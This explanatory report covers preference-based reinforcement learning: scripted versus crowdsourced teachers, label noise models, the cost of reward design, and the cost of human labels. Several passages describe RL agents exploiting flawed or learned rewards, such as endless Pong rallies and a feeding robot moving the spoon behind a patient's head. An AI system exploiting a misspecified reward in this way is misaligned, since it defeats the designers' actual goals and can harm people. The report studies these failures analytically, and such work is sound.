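# Annotation cost and data-efficiency of crowdsourced feedback and scripted teachers in reinforcement learning

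## Learning a reward from comparisons instead of writing one

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Ordinarily a designer writes the rule that produces the score. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a teacher instead picks the better of two short examples of behaviour, and a neural network learns to produce the score from many such choices. The teacher may be a person, often a paid worker with no expertise in the task, or a script that computes each answer from a prewritten rule. A person's answers take time, cost money and contain mistakes. A script's answers are free and consistent, but somebody has to be able to write the rule. Most published figures on how few comparisons suffice come from scripts, so it matters whether the two kinds of answer are equally useful for training.

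### Agents, policies and rewards

The learning program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step it observes the state of the environment and chooses an action, which leads to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, now usually a neural network that maps states to probabilities over actions. The reward function gives a number for each step, and the return is the sum of those numbers over a run, often with later rewards counting slightly less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward signal alone determines whether a decision counts as good. The agent therefore has no incentive to respect anything the designer leaves out of the reward function.

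The reward function for the game of Pong is short, with plus one for a point won and minus one for a point lost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two household tasks that have no obvious reward function, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The function can use only what the robot's sensors measure, so "clean" and "scrambled" would have to be defined in those terms. Acrobatic drone flight is difficult to score for another reason. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) argues that qualities such as the smoothness, timing or style of a loop are hard to capture in a formula, even when observers readily see them.

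In practice, designers write rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight self-driving publications whose authors described their process. All eight teams wrote a weighted sum, watched what the trained car did, and adjusted the sum until they were satisfied. Some errors in such a sum are harmless, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones. In a traffic simulation in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), penalising lane changes too lightly led to worse results by the true measure, but penalising acceleration too lightly did not.

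Even the rewards that come with research benchmarks can score bad behavior highly. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the authors watched trained policies on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid. Of 67 policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-written reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Two raters are very few, but there is also strong evidence against the reward that doesn't depend on their judgment. The team scripted one policy that hops along facing backwards and another that rocks in place, and these earned about as much.

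A person who can't write a reward function for walking can still recognise a walk. They could demonstrate the behaviour, but few people can show a robot with six joints and a body unlike their own how to move. Scoring every step by hand is impractical because training can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Comparing two short clips is much easier.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. Their system uses two neural networks, a policy and a reward model that predicts the reward nobody has written down. It repeats five steps.

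1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the system stores what happens. At the very beginning the policy is random, and so is the behaviour.
2. The system cuts the stored behaviour into segments of one to two seconds and chooses pairs of them to send out as queries. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks this turned out worse than choosing at random.
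3. A teacher compares the two segments and picks one, declares a tie, or gives up. The system discards the pairs on which the teacher gave up.
4. The system fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.
5. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, using the reward model's output where it would normally use a reward function. The improved agent goes back to the first step and produces behaviour that the reward model has not met before.

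The steps run in parallel, so the agent does not have to wait for a person's judgment. The reward model reduces the feedback needed because it scores every step of the agent's experience after a teacher has judged less than 1% of it.

The timing of the labels matters. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the scripted labels at the start, then training the agent without further queries. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on for ever. The reward model had been trained only on early, clumsy play and had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent then maximised that part.

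In online training, labels keep coming in while the agent learns, whereas offline training fixes both the behaviour and the labels beforehand. Offline, researchers collect comparisons of segments from a stored dataset of behaviour, fit a reward model to them, use the model to assign a reward to every stored step, and train a policy on the result with no new interaction. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses this method, as does *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), whose labelling platform supports both modes. The Pong failure comes from a setup between the two, in which the labels stopped but the behaviour kept changing. With offline data, a person and a script can label exactly the same pairs, and other researchers can reuse the labels, but nobody can ask the teacher about behaviour outside the dataset.

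### From choices to numbers

Fitting the reward model requires a link between rewards, which are numbers, and comparisons, which are not. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is

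P(A preferred) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

The cross-entropy loss measures how badly this prediction fits the teacher's answer. Let y be 1 if the teacher chose A, 0 if the teacher chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. Then, with natural logarithms,

loss = −[ y · log P(A preferred) + (1 − y) · log P(B preferred) ].

Suppose the predicted totals are 3 for A and 2 for B. The probability that the teacher prefers A is e³ / (e³ + e²), or 20.09 / 27.47, which is 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the teacher chooses A, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if the teacher chooses B. A tie gives a loss of 0.81, the average of the two. Training changes the network's weights to lower the summed loss over all comparisons. An answer of A widens the gap between the two totals, and an answer of B narrows it. The gradient of the loss with respect to that gap has size 0.27 for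 A and 0.73 for B, so the less expected answer changes the model more.

The formula uses only the difference between the totals. Totals of 103 and 102 would give the same 0.73, so researchers rescale the model's output before they train a policy on it. A choice between two segments also carries at most one bit of information, however long the teacher thought about it, which partly explains why a reward model needs hundreds or thousands of comparisons.

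The formula makes two assumptions about teachers that people do not always meet. The first is that a teacher almost never errs when one segment is far better, but a tired worker can press the wrong key on any pair. If the predicted total rewards differ by 10, one such slip produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of either answer above 0.05 and caps the loss from any one slip at about 3. The second assumption is that a teacher adds up the moments of a segment with equal weight. Kim and colleagues doubt this because people respond strongly to striking moments such as a fall, so their reward model learns a weight for each moment. Merk and colleagues instead replaced the exponential formula with one that accounts for the reward model's uncertainty.

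### People and scripts as teachers

The human teachers in these experiments range from paid workers to the researchers themselves. Christiano and colleagues mostly used contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description and then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs. Yuan and colleagues hired about 100 workers, none with experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. Kim and colleagues labelled their own data because, they argued, control tasks need expert judgement. The cost of such labels depends on pay, speed and the amount of checking.

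A scripted teacher uses the task's reward function to add up the reward over each segment, then returns the segment with the higher total. A teacher that always does this is called an oracle teacher. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes variants that imitate human error. A scripted teacher works only where somebody has already written a reward function, so the agent could have trained on that function directly. Researchers deliberately hide the function from the agent and measure how much of it the agent recovers from the script's comparisons. This makes the script a cheap and repeatable substitute for people in tests of a new method, though its answers may not match theirs.

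### What counts as a usable reward model

One way to test a reward model is to measure its accuracy, which is how often it ranks pairs held out from the fitting as the teacher did. This requires no further training and is the usual measure for language models, where the segments are written answers. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), an accuracy benchmark, correlate well with how reward models perform in use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cautions that during training the reward model has to judge the current policy's own outputs, which may look nothing like the benchmark's.

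For robot control, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 scripted comparisons per task and then trained policies on those models. That is far more comparisons than most projects could buy from people.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, trained on reward model | Success rate, trained on true reward |
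|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning had worked, since on every task the reward model scored the failing policy higher than the successful one. In the feeding task, most of the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the model had learned to reward moving the spoon in one direction. The robot therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The held-out comparisons did not include this behaviour, so accuracy on them could not reveal it.

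A more demanding test is therefore to train a policy on the reward model and measure its return under the true reward function. Researchers usually normalise this return. Yuan and colleagues set a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100, while others divide by the score of an agent trained on the true reward. Measuring return reveals the failures that Tien and colleagues found, but it can mislead if the reward function doesn't reflect success at the task. On a door-opening task in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the method with the highest return had a relatively low rate of opening the door.

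When nobody has written a goal as a function, people have to judge the final behaviour. Christiano and colleagues trained a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips from 900 human comparisons, made in under an hour, and the evidence that it worked is a video. Kim and colleagues had evaluators choose between anonymised runs from agents trained on different reward models. These judgements have limits. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the two raters agreed well on whether a task was complete (a correlation of 0.83) but much less on whether the behaviour looked natural (0.54). They also had only video, in which force is hard to see, and one of the policies in that work pressed on a patient's arm with more than three kilonewtons.

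### Why the usual score favours the script

Most experiments that compare human labels with scripted ones measure the final policy's return, using the same reward function that produced the scripted labels. An oracle teacher therefore makes no errors by definition. When a person's labels depart from the function, the score can fall either because the person was careless or because the function is wrong and the person is right, and the score cannot separate the two cases. Some departures raise the score. Christiano and colleagues found that in the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars, which helped the agent outscore one trained on the true reward.

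How much this matters depends on how often people and reward functions disagree. Merk and colleagues found that their hand-written reward for drone acrobatics agreed with human judgement on only 60.7% of comparisons, when chance would give about 50%. Kim and colleagues found high disagreement between human and scripted teachers on all their tasks. In one maze example, the human teacher noticed which way the robot was heading, which the script did not take into account. They warn that evaluation with scripted teachers can mislead. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) supports this warning, since one of the methods it compared did much worse on scripted labels than on human ones. The disagreement seemed to matter less in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), where people rated single runs instead of comparing pairs. They often gave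 different ratings to runs with similar returns, yet agents trained on human and on simulated ratings performed similarly.

Experimenters can reduce the bias by aligning the two teachers' goals. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large joint forces from their robot tasks because a person watching a clip cannot see the forces. They also gave contractors instructions that nearly spelled out the reward function. For one robot, contractors were to favour movement to the right and break near-ties by height. This makes the comparison between teachers fairer, but it then measures how accurately people can apply somebody else's rule.

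The alternative is to score the policy on something other than the reward. Yuan and colleagues did this in simulated driving by counting successful runs. Their hand-written reward combined eight factors. Policies trained on crowdsourced labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for scripted labels and 70% for policies trained directly on the hand-written reward. About three quarters of the difference between crowdsourced and scripted labels came from one scenario, a left turn across traffic, and each figure is based on three training runs.

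## How a scripted teacher makes labels, and what it costs to write

The simplest scripted teacher is the oracle teacher, which always picks the segment with the higher total reward. Early work tested methods on this teacher, although no real person is so reliable. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced SimTeacher, a scripted teacher with adjustable faults, and a set of benchmark tasks. Researchers still use SimTeacher's settings. For example, *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses them to test how well a method copes with imperfect feedback.

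### Inside SimTeacher

SimTeacher receives a pair of segments and works through four steps.

1. It adds up the true reward over each segment. If both totals fall below a skip threshold, it discards the query, as a person might when neither clip shows the desired behaviour.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a tie threshold, it records a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws a winner at random, with probabilities from the Bradley–Terry model.
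4. With probability ε it reverses the answer, to imitate an accidental slip.

The random draw uses the same formula as a reward model does, with the true reward in place of the predicted one and two extra settings:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · (S(B) − S(A)))), where S = γ^(H−1) · r₁ + … + γ · r₍H−1₎ + r₍H₎.

H is the number of steps in a segment, and r₁ to r₍H₎ are the true rewards at those steps. The discount γ models short-sightedness. At γ = 1 every step counts equally, and at lower values later steps count more than earlier ones. The rationality constant β controls how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the higher score. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the probability of picking the higher-scoring segment approaches certainty.

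The oracle teacher is SimTeacher with both thresholds at 0, γ = 1, ε = 0 and β = ∞. Lee and colleagues define five more teachers that each change one setting, so experiments can isolate the effect of a single fault. Stoc sets β to 1, Myopic sets γ to 0.9, and Mistake sets ε to 0.1. Skip raises the skip threshold, and Equal raises the tie threshold.

Lee and colleagues set the threshold for Skip and Equal to a tenth of the total reward the current policy averages over the length of a segment. A fixed threshold would not work because reward scales differ between tasks. If the policy averages a total of 600 over a 1,000-step episode, it averages about 30 over a 50-step segment, so the threshold is 3. The threshold rises as the agent improves.

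### One pair, several answers

Suppose the reward is the distance a robot moves forward at each step. In segment A the robot lunges and then almost stops, earning rewards of 8, 1 and 1. In segment B it almost stands still and then lunges, earning rewards of 1, 1 and 7.

| Teacher | Score for A | Score for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 | 1 + 1 + 7 = 9 | A |
| Myopic (γ = 0.9) | 6.48 + 0.9 + 1 = 8.38 | 0.81 + 0.9 + 7 = 8.71 | B |
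| Mistake (ε = 0.1) | 10 | 9 | A with probability 0.9, otherwise B |
| Stoc (β = 1) | 10 | 9 | A with probability 0.73, otherwise B |

The Myopic teacher would answer B every time. Its bias toward later steps is mild over three steps but severe over the 50-step segments that Lee and colleagues used for walking robots, where the first step has a weight of about 0.006 and the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight.

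The Mistake and Stoc teachers both err at random, but on different pairs. If segment B had earned nothing, the Mistake teacher would still choose it one time in ten, and the Stoc teacher about once in 22,000. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that Stoc is noisy mainly on close comparisons, whereas Mistake mislabels easy and hard pairs alike and so produces labels that no reward function can explain.

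Stoc's error rate also depends on the units of the reward. If the distances in the example were in units a tenth as long, every reward would be ten times larger and Stoc would choose A 99.995% of the time. The other three teachers would answer as before. Lee and colleagues adjusted their thresholds for the scale of each task but kept β at 1 throughout, so Stoc may have made far more errors on one task than on another.

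### How agents fared with each teacher

B-Pref has two walking tasks, one for a simulated two-legged robot (Walker) and one for a simulated four-legged robot (Quadruped), and two tasks in which a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a target. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and averaged the middle half of the results. They scored the walking robots by dividing the true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and the arm by counting successes.

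Lee and colleagues compared two learning methods, PrefPPO and PEBBLE. PrefPPO updates the system by Christiano and colleagues with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE keeps all of the agent's past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can learn from each step many times. It also begins with a period of exploration without any reward, because a teacher can give little useful feedback on a random policy's movements. To make the comparison fair, Lee and colleagues gave PrefPPO the same exploration period. PEBBLE still did better on most tasks, by the widest margin with the robot arm.

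Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the teachers that never gave a wrong answer (Oracle, Skip and Equal), but often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. To compensate for wrong answers, Lee and colleagues also tried assuming that a tenth of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues had done. This helped only marginally with the Mistake teacher on Walker.

On Quadruped, the Skip and Equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. The text of *B-Pref* describes Skip as leaving out pairs with similar behaviour, but the algorithm leaves out pairs in which both segments score poorly. The loss function plausibly explains Equal's advantage. An oracle teacher gives the same label to segments with total rewards of 10 and 9.99 as to segments with totals of 10 and 0. If the reward model already predicts equal totals for the close pair, which is nearly right, the oracle's label pushes the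 predictions apart, while a tie label leaves them unchanged.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of test in *RIME* and reported actual scores for each teacher. Their method, RIME, filters out suspicious labels, but they also report results for plain PEBBLE. Walker and Quadruped returns have a maximum of 1,000, and scores on the arm tasks are success percentages.

| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic | Mistake, 30% wrong |
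|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 | 431 |
| Quadruped | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 | 125 |
| Button Press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 22 |
| Hammer | 37 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 9 |

The error rate in the last column is three times the one in B-Pref. At 10%, PEBBLE's scores fell noticeably, to 749 on Walker and 93% on Button Press. At 30% they collapsed, even though Cheng and colleagues allowed two to four times as many labels as at the lower error rates.

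The advantage of ties and skips is less certain. The scores for the four teachers without random slips are averages of five runs, and the runs varied widely. With the oracle teacher, the standard deviation was 194 on Quadruped and 45 percentage points on Hammer. MRN, another method in the same comparison, did slightly better on Quadruped with the oracle teacher than with Equal or Skip.

People may not err in the same way as these teachers, a limitation Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the pattern of errors could matter a great deal. They trained agents with RIME and kept the share of wrong labels fixed, but varied which pairs received them. With 40% of labels wrong, a walker scored 120 when the errors fell at random and 360 when they fell on pairs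 of similar movements, where a wrong answer does little damage. On a running task, the agent scored 309 with random errors but only 2 when the errors fell on the pairs about which the reward model was least certain. These too are averages of five runs, but the gaps are wide. Labels from two groups of workers with the same error rate could therefore differ greatly in usefulness, a difference that SimTeacher's Mistake setting would not capture.

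### What the reward behind the script costs

Once the script exists, each additional label takes very little computing time. The effort goes into the reward function, and the easiest kind to write, which gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else, makes a poor teacher. Early in training, hardly any short segments contain a success, so both segments in a pair usually total 0 and the oracle teacher has no basis for choosing between them. (As Lee and colleagues define it, the oracle then picks the second segment by default.) A useful script needs a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress at every step. B-Pref includes only tasks that already had a dense reward.

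Yuan and colleagues had to write a dense reward for their simulated driving tasks. The reward has eight parts and took what they call "a number of tweaks and iterations" to write.

| Part of the reward | Value |
|---|---|
| Progress | Distance travelled in the step |
| Reaching the goal | +20 |
| Ending within 20 metres of the goal | Distance to the goal divided by 5, at most 10 |
| Collision | −40 |
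| Leaving the road or lane, or driving the wrong way | −6 |
| Driving in the lane that leads to the goal | +0.3 |
| Changing lanes | −1 |
| Each time step of 0.1 seconds | −0.3 |

Each number in the formula weighs things that are hard to compare, and a mistake is easy to miss. If the distance is in metres, a car that drives 100 metres in the correct lane and then crashes earns 60, while a car that stays parked in that lane earns 0 because the lane bonus cancels the time penalty. An oracle teacher would always label the crash as the better behaviour. The bonus for ending near the goal also looks odd. As printed, it gives 4 points to a car that stops 20 metres short and 1 point to a car that stops 5 metres short, though Yuan and colleagues meant it to encourage a close approach. The code may differ from the printed formula, and policies trained on this reward still completed 70% of their drives,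 so such flaws need not prevent a policy from learning to drive.

They are common, however. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions for which this comparison could be calculated, seven scored the crash higher. The other two ranked the pair correctly but still allowed far too much risk. By the paper's rough estimate, even the strictest of the nine would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American.

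Experts also make mistakes on problems much simpler than driving. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 specialists in reinforcement learning to train an agent on a small grid. The agent has to drink before it can eat, and the aim is to keep it fed for as many steps as possible. The reward needs only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Yet 53% of the specialists wrote a reward whose best policy was not the behaviour they wanted. They tended to grade each situation as good or bad in isolation, while the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. For example, a high reward for being hungry but not thirsty can make it optimal to stand by the water and drink for ever.

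Booth and colleagues also found that 68% of the specialists had fitted their reward to the particular learning algorithm or settings they were using. In separate computer experiments, rewards that worked well under one choice of algorithm or settings often worked badly under another. A benchmark's reward may have been fitted in the same way, in which case a scripted teacher that uses it passes its quirks on to every method under test.

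Language models now do much of the work of writing reward programs. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares, a model proposes several reward programs, the system trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most successful program. The results often beat hand-written rewards. In one round on a button-pressing task, all eight proposals passed the checks for coding errors, but the success rates of the policies trained on them ranged from 0% to 89%. A full search in that work involved training 40 policies. This replaces much of the expert's labour with computing, but the search still needs a way to pick the best policy. Some systems use the benchmark's score, which requires an existing measure of success. Others use an AI judge that evaluates images of the behaviour and may miss whatever the camera does not show.

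### The circularity, and the case for scripts anyway

A scripted teacher needs a reward function to produce its free labels, so it can't replace people on tasks whose reward nobody can write. When a task does have a reward function, the agent could train on it directly, and nobody would need to buy labels. Cheng and colleagues accordingly treat training on the true reward as the upper bound for every method that learns from comparisons.

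With effort, experts can write a reward function for some tasks that have been taught from human comparisons. One example is the backflip that Christiano and colleagues taught this way. Cheng and colleagues used an expert-written reward function for the backflip as a scripted teacher, and five students without robotics training disagreed with it on nearly 40% of pairs. Cheng and colleagues count all these disagreements as the students' errors, though some may be due to faults in the reward function.

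Yuan and colleagues make the related objection that benchmarks built on scripts simulate an expert with unlimited time, whereas projects increasingly buy labels from large groups of non-experts, who can be confused or even hostile.

The main argument for scripted teachers is that experiments need so many labels. Results in reinforcement learning vary so much from run to run that a single run is weak evidence, as the Hammer scores show. In online training, every run also produces its own behaviour and needs fresh labels. Cheng and colleagues compared five methods on Button Press, with ten runs each and 10,000 labels per run at the lower error rates. That is half a million labels for one task at one error rate. At the pace of the backflip experiment, about 900 comparisons an hour, a person would need some 555 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. A script also lets researchers repeat an experiment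 with exactly the same kind of fault and use the known reward to score the final policy.

This is a good reason to use scripts for choosing between methods, provided that the method that does better under a script also does better with people. Cheng and colleagues checked this on a small scale. With 100 labels from the five students, RIME learned the backflip and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, as it had on most of the scripted tasks with wrong labels. The same reason does not justify using an oracle teacher to estimate how many labels people would need to give. An oracle teacher's answers are never wrong, and the scores under Mistake show how quickly the same methods can fail when some answers are.

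## What a crowdsourced label costs to collect

When nobody can write a reward function, people have to supply labels instead. At current rates of pay, a human label for a short video clip can cost from about one cent to more than a dollar, depending mostly on how many people judge each pair of clips and how long each person takes.

### The parts of the bill

The cost of a set of human labels is

cost = F + (N / (1 − d)) · v · (t / 3600) · w.

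N is the number of usable labels the project needs, and d is the share of pairs it discards, for example because workers could not compare the clips. Each pair receives v votes, each vote takes t seconds, and an hour of a worker's time costs w. F is the total of the costs that do not grow with the number of labels, such as writing instructions, preparing examples, introducing workers to the task and paying an expert to check their answers.

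Christiano and colleagues roughly estimated the cost of labels for their Atari games. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query, so 5,000 labels took roughly 5 hours, or 3.6 seconds each. At the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, this comes to $36, or about 0.7 cents a label. Training took about a day on a machine with one Nvidia K80 graphics chip, which rented for about $700 a month, so the computing cost about $25. Since the two costs were already similar, they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

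The estimate counts one vote per pair, leaves out discarded pairs and fixed costs, and assumes the legal minimum wage. An agent with a scripted teacher needs the same $25 of computing, so using people instead of a script adds $36.

### Pay in 2026

These are 2017 prices. Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants, now recommends paying at least $12 an hour and requires at least $8, and it charges a platform fee on top. It calculates the hourly rate from the median time participants take, so a researcher who underestimates that time underpays. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which paid workers to label interview quotes, raised the payment to $12 an hour after its first time estimate proved too low. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) also paid participants $12 an hour.

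Workers expect similar rates. In a survey for *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), the hourly rate they considered acceptable for long-running studies averaged about $13 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, $10.50 on Prolific and $8.50 on Toloka, another crowdsourcing platform.

At $12 an hour, the 5,000 labels would cost $60 before fees, or 1.2 cents each. The computing price is harder to update, because the K80 dates from 2014 and its 2017 rental price is a poor guide to training costs on current hardware. But the formula gives a break-even point for any computing bill. If the computing for a training run costs $25, the labels cost more than the computing when the run needs more than about 2,100 of them.

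### Clip length and time per vote

The time per vote depends partly on the length of the clips. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation, so shortening the clips further saved little time. With longer clips, the time for a judgement grew roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportion held, which were between one and two seconds long.

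Christiano and colleagues also tested single frames on their simulated robots, using scripted labels. The agents did much worse than with clips and would have needed many more comparisons to do as well. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long.

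A clip can also be too short to judge. Christiano and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their agent never got past the first level of the game Q*bert with human labels. Contractors had instructions to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip. This keeps votes quick, but the agent gets no credit for a clever preparation if the benefit comes after the clip ends.

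Crowded scenes take longer to judge. For *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025), five participants ranked 500 pairs of traffic simulations by realism. They took an average of 0.7 seconds per pair with one vehicle in the scene, 9.8 seconds with 20 and 42.1 seconds with 80. The first figure seems too short for a careful look at two simulations, and the researchers call the test useful but not exhaustive. They estimated that one person would need about 633 days to label all the pairs in their experiments. At $12 an hour, that would cost about $61,000 if they meant eight-hour days, or $182,000 if they meant 24-hour days. They avoided this expense by ranking the simulations automatically according to their distance from recorded human driving.

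Other kinds of judgement also take longer than judging game clips. Participants in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) spent an average of 27 seconds on each query when choosing signals for a robot to use, and people in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took about 57 seconds to judge a chatbot's text.

Much of this time goes into watching or reading, so asking for several judgements at once can be efficient. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compared two videos of a robot on several criteria, and the average time per label was lower than when they gave a single overall preference. However, five judgements of one pair are not equivalent to overall preferences on five different pairs, because they give more information about that pair but add no new behaviour to the reward model's training data.

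### Bits per hour

Another measure of labeling effort is how much information each person provides. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) put this at only "a few hundred bits per hour" in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

A short calculation shows where a figure of this size comes from. Ibarz and colleagues assumed a pace of 750 labels an hour, or 4.8 seconds each. At no more than one bit per choice, that makes at most 750 bits an hour. Errors reduce this. If a person picks the wrong clip with probability e, each answer carries at most

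1 + e · log₂ e + (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

bits. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates between 5% and 10% in their human labels, which gives 0.71 and 0.53 bits per answer, or roughly 540 and 400 bits an hour. For comparison, 500 bits would store about 60 characters of plain text. At $12 an hour, each bit costs two to three cents.

An answer adds even less useful information when the reward model already predicts it well. If the model correctly gives one clip a 90% chance of winning, even an error-free answer adds only 0.47 bits on average. A project can therefore get more for its money by choosing more informative queries, provided they don't take much longer to answer. The method in *Beyond Labels* (2026) estimates how many seconds a person will need for each query and chooses those with the highest expected information per second. In the paper's crowdsourced timing experiments, where people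 judged the sentiment of words, response time rose roughly linearly with the number of items on the screen, although individual responses varied a lot.

### Several votes on each pair

To guard against individual errors, a project can ask several people to label the same pair and use the majority answer. This multiplies the labelling cost by the number of votes. The table shows the effect for 2,000 pairs at $12 an hour, excluding platform fees, fixed costs and discarded pairs.

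| Material | Votes per pair | Seconds per vote | Hours of work | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short clips | 1 | 3.6 | 2 | $24 |
| Short clips | 3 | 3.6 | 6 | $72 |
| Short clips | 50 | 3.6 | 100 | $1,200 |
| Traffic with 20 vehicles | 1 | 9.8 | 5.4 | $65 |
| Traffic with 80 vehicles | 1 | 42.1 | 23.4 | $281 |
| Traffic with 80 vehicles | 3 | 42.1 | 70.2 | $842 |

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used fifty votes per pair in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, which compares crowdsourced and scripted labels for a simulated walking robot. They needed many votes on the same pair because they wanted to measure how much people agree with one another. An ordinary project would not need to measure this, and the value of additional votes depends on how often a single worker errs.

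Metcalf and colleagues also show how discarded pairs add to the cost. In each of ten rounds per task they sent 200 pairs to the crowd, although they needed only 100 labels, because they expected to lose some. They dropped a pair when the most common answer was "cannot tell", and this removed at most 27 of the 200, or 13.5%. At that rate, 116 pairs would have been enough on average to produce 100 labels. With the safety margin and the 50 votes, they collected 100 votes for every label that a training run used. At 3.6 seconds a vote and $12 an hour, such a label would cost $1.20, a hundred times the price of a single vote. (Metcalf and colleagues do not report the actual time per vote. They paid for each pair according to how long they expected it to take.)

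Across three tasks, 2,033 people gave an average of 138 votes each, or about 280,000 in all. At 3.6 seconds per vote, the average worker would have spent about eight minutes voting. A large crowd can finish quickly, but each worker has little time to get used to the task.

The formula also leaves out waiting time, because workers in online training have to be available while the agent learns. Ibarz and colleagues planned 6,800 labels for a full run, about nine hours of work, but the run needed them in small batches. People labelled new clips about every six hours, so a run of 500 training rounds lasts more than ten days. After the first 500 labels, an average session required about 150 answers, or some 12 minutes of work. A scripted teacher answered at the end of every round without delay. Christiano and colleagues had contractors sign up for time slots in a spreadsheet, but the contractors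 still gave feedback at uneven rates. Sometimes the contractors had to wait because the server had run out of clips.

### Preparing and checking the workers

Yuan and colleagues describe their crowdsourcing in unusual detail. They used about 100 workers, aged 18 to 45, from a wide range of professions. The workers answered 2,000 queries for each of 29 tasks and 4,000 for another, in which they compared a walking robot's speed, stride and three other attributes. The clips lasted two to four seconds.

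Yuan and colleagues do not report pay or time per label, but the clip lengths allow a minimum estimate. Watching every pair once, with both clips side by side, would take 60 hours and cost $720 at $12 an hour. This assumes one vote per pair and no time for thinking or rewatching.

The preparation had several steps.

1. Each worker received a description of the task and rules for judging it.
2. The researchers labelled five example pairs and explained their reasoning in detail. For Atari games, they also asked workers to play for at least ten minutes.
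3. They mixed a small number of pairs with expert answers into the work, and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold.
4. They looked through the labels while the work was going on, and improved the task description when they saw common problems.

Yuan and colleagues tested the first three steps on the driving task with a left turn across traffic. Experts labelled 300 segments, and five workers each labelled 100 under three conditions. The first condition provided only the task description, the second added the examples, and the third added the accuracy filter. Each addition improved accuracy significantly, and they report 98% agreement with the experts under the third condition.

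This is good evidence that preparation helps, though 98% is probably too high to expect elsewhere. The filter removes labels that disagree with the experts, and the test then measures that same agreement, so part of the improvement follows from the method itself. The filter also raises d in the cost formula, and Yuan and colleagues do not say how many labels it removed. The result also comes from only one of 30 tasks, and that task's rules leave little room for interpretation.

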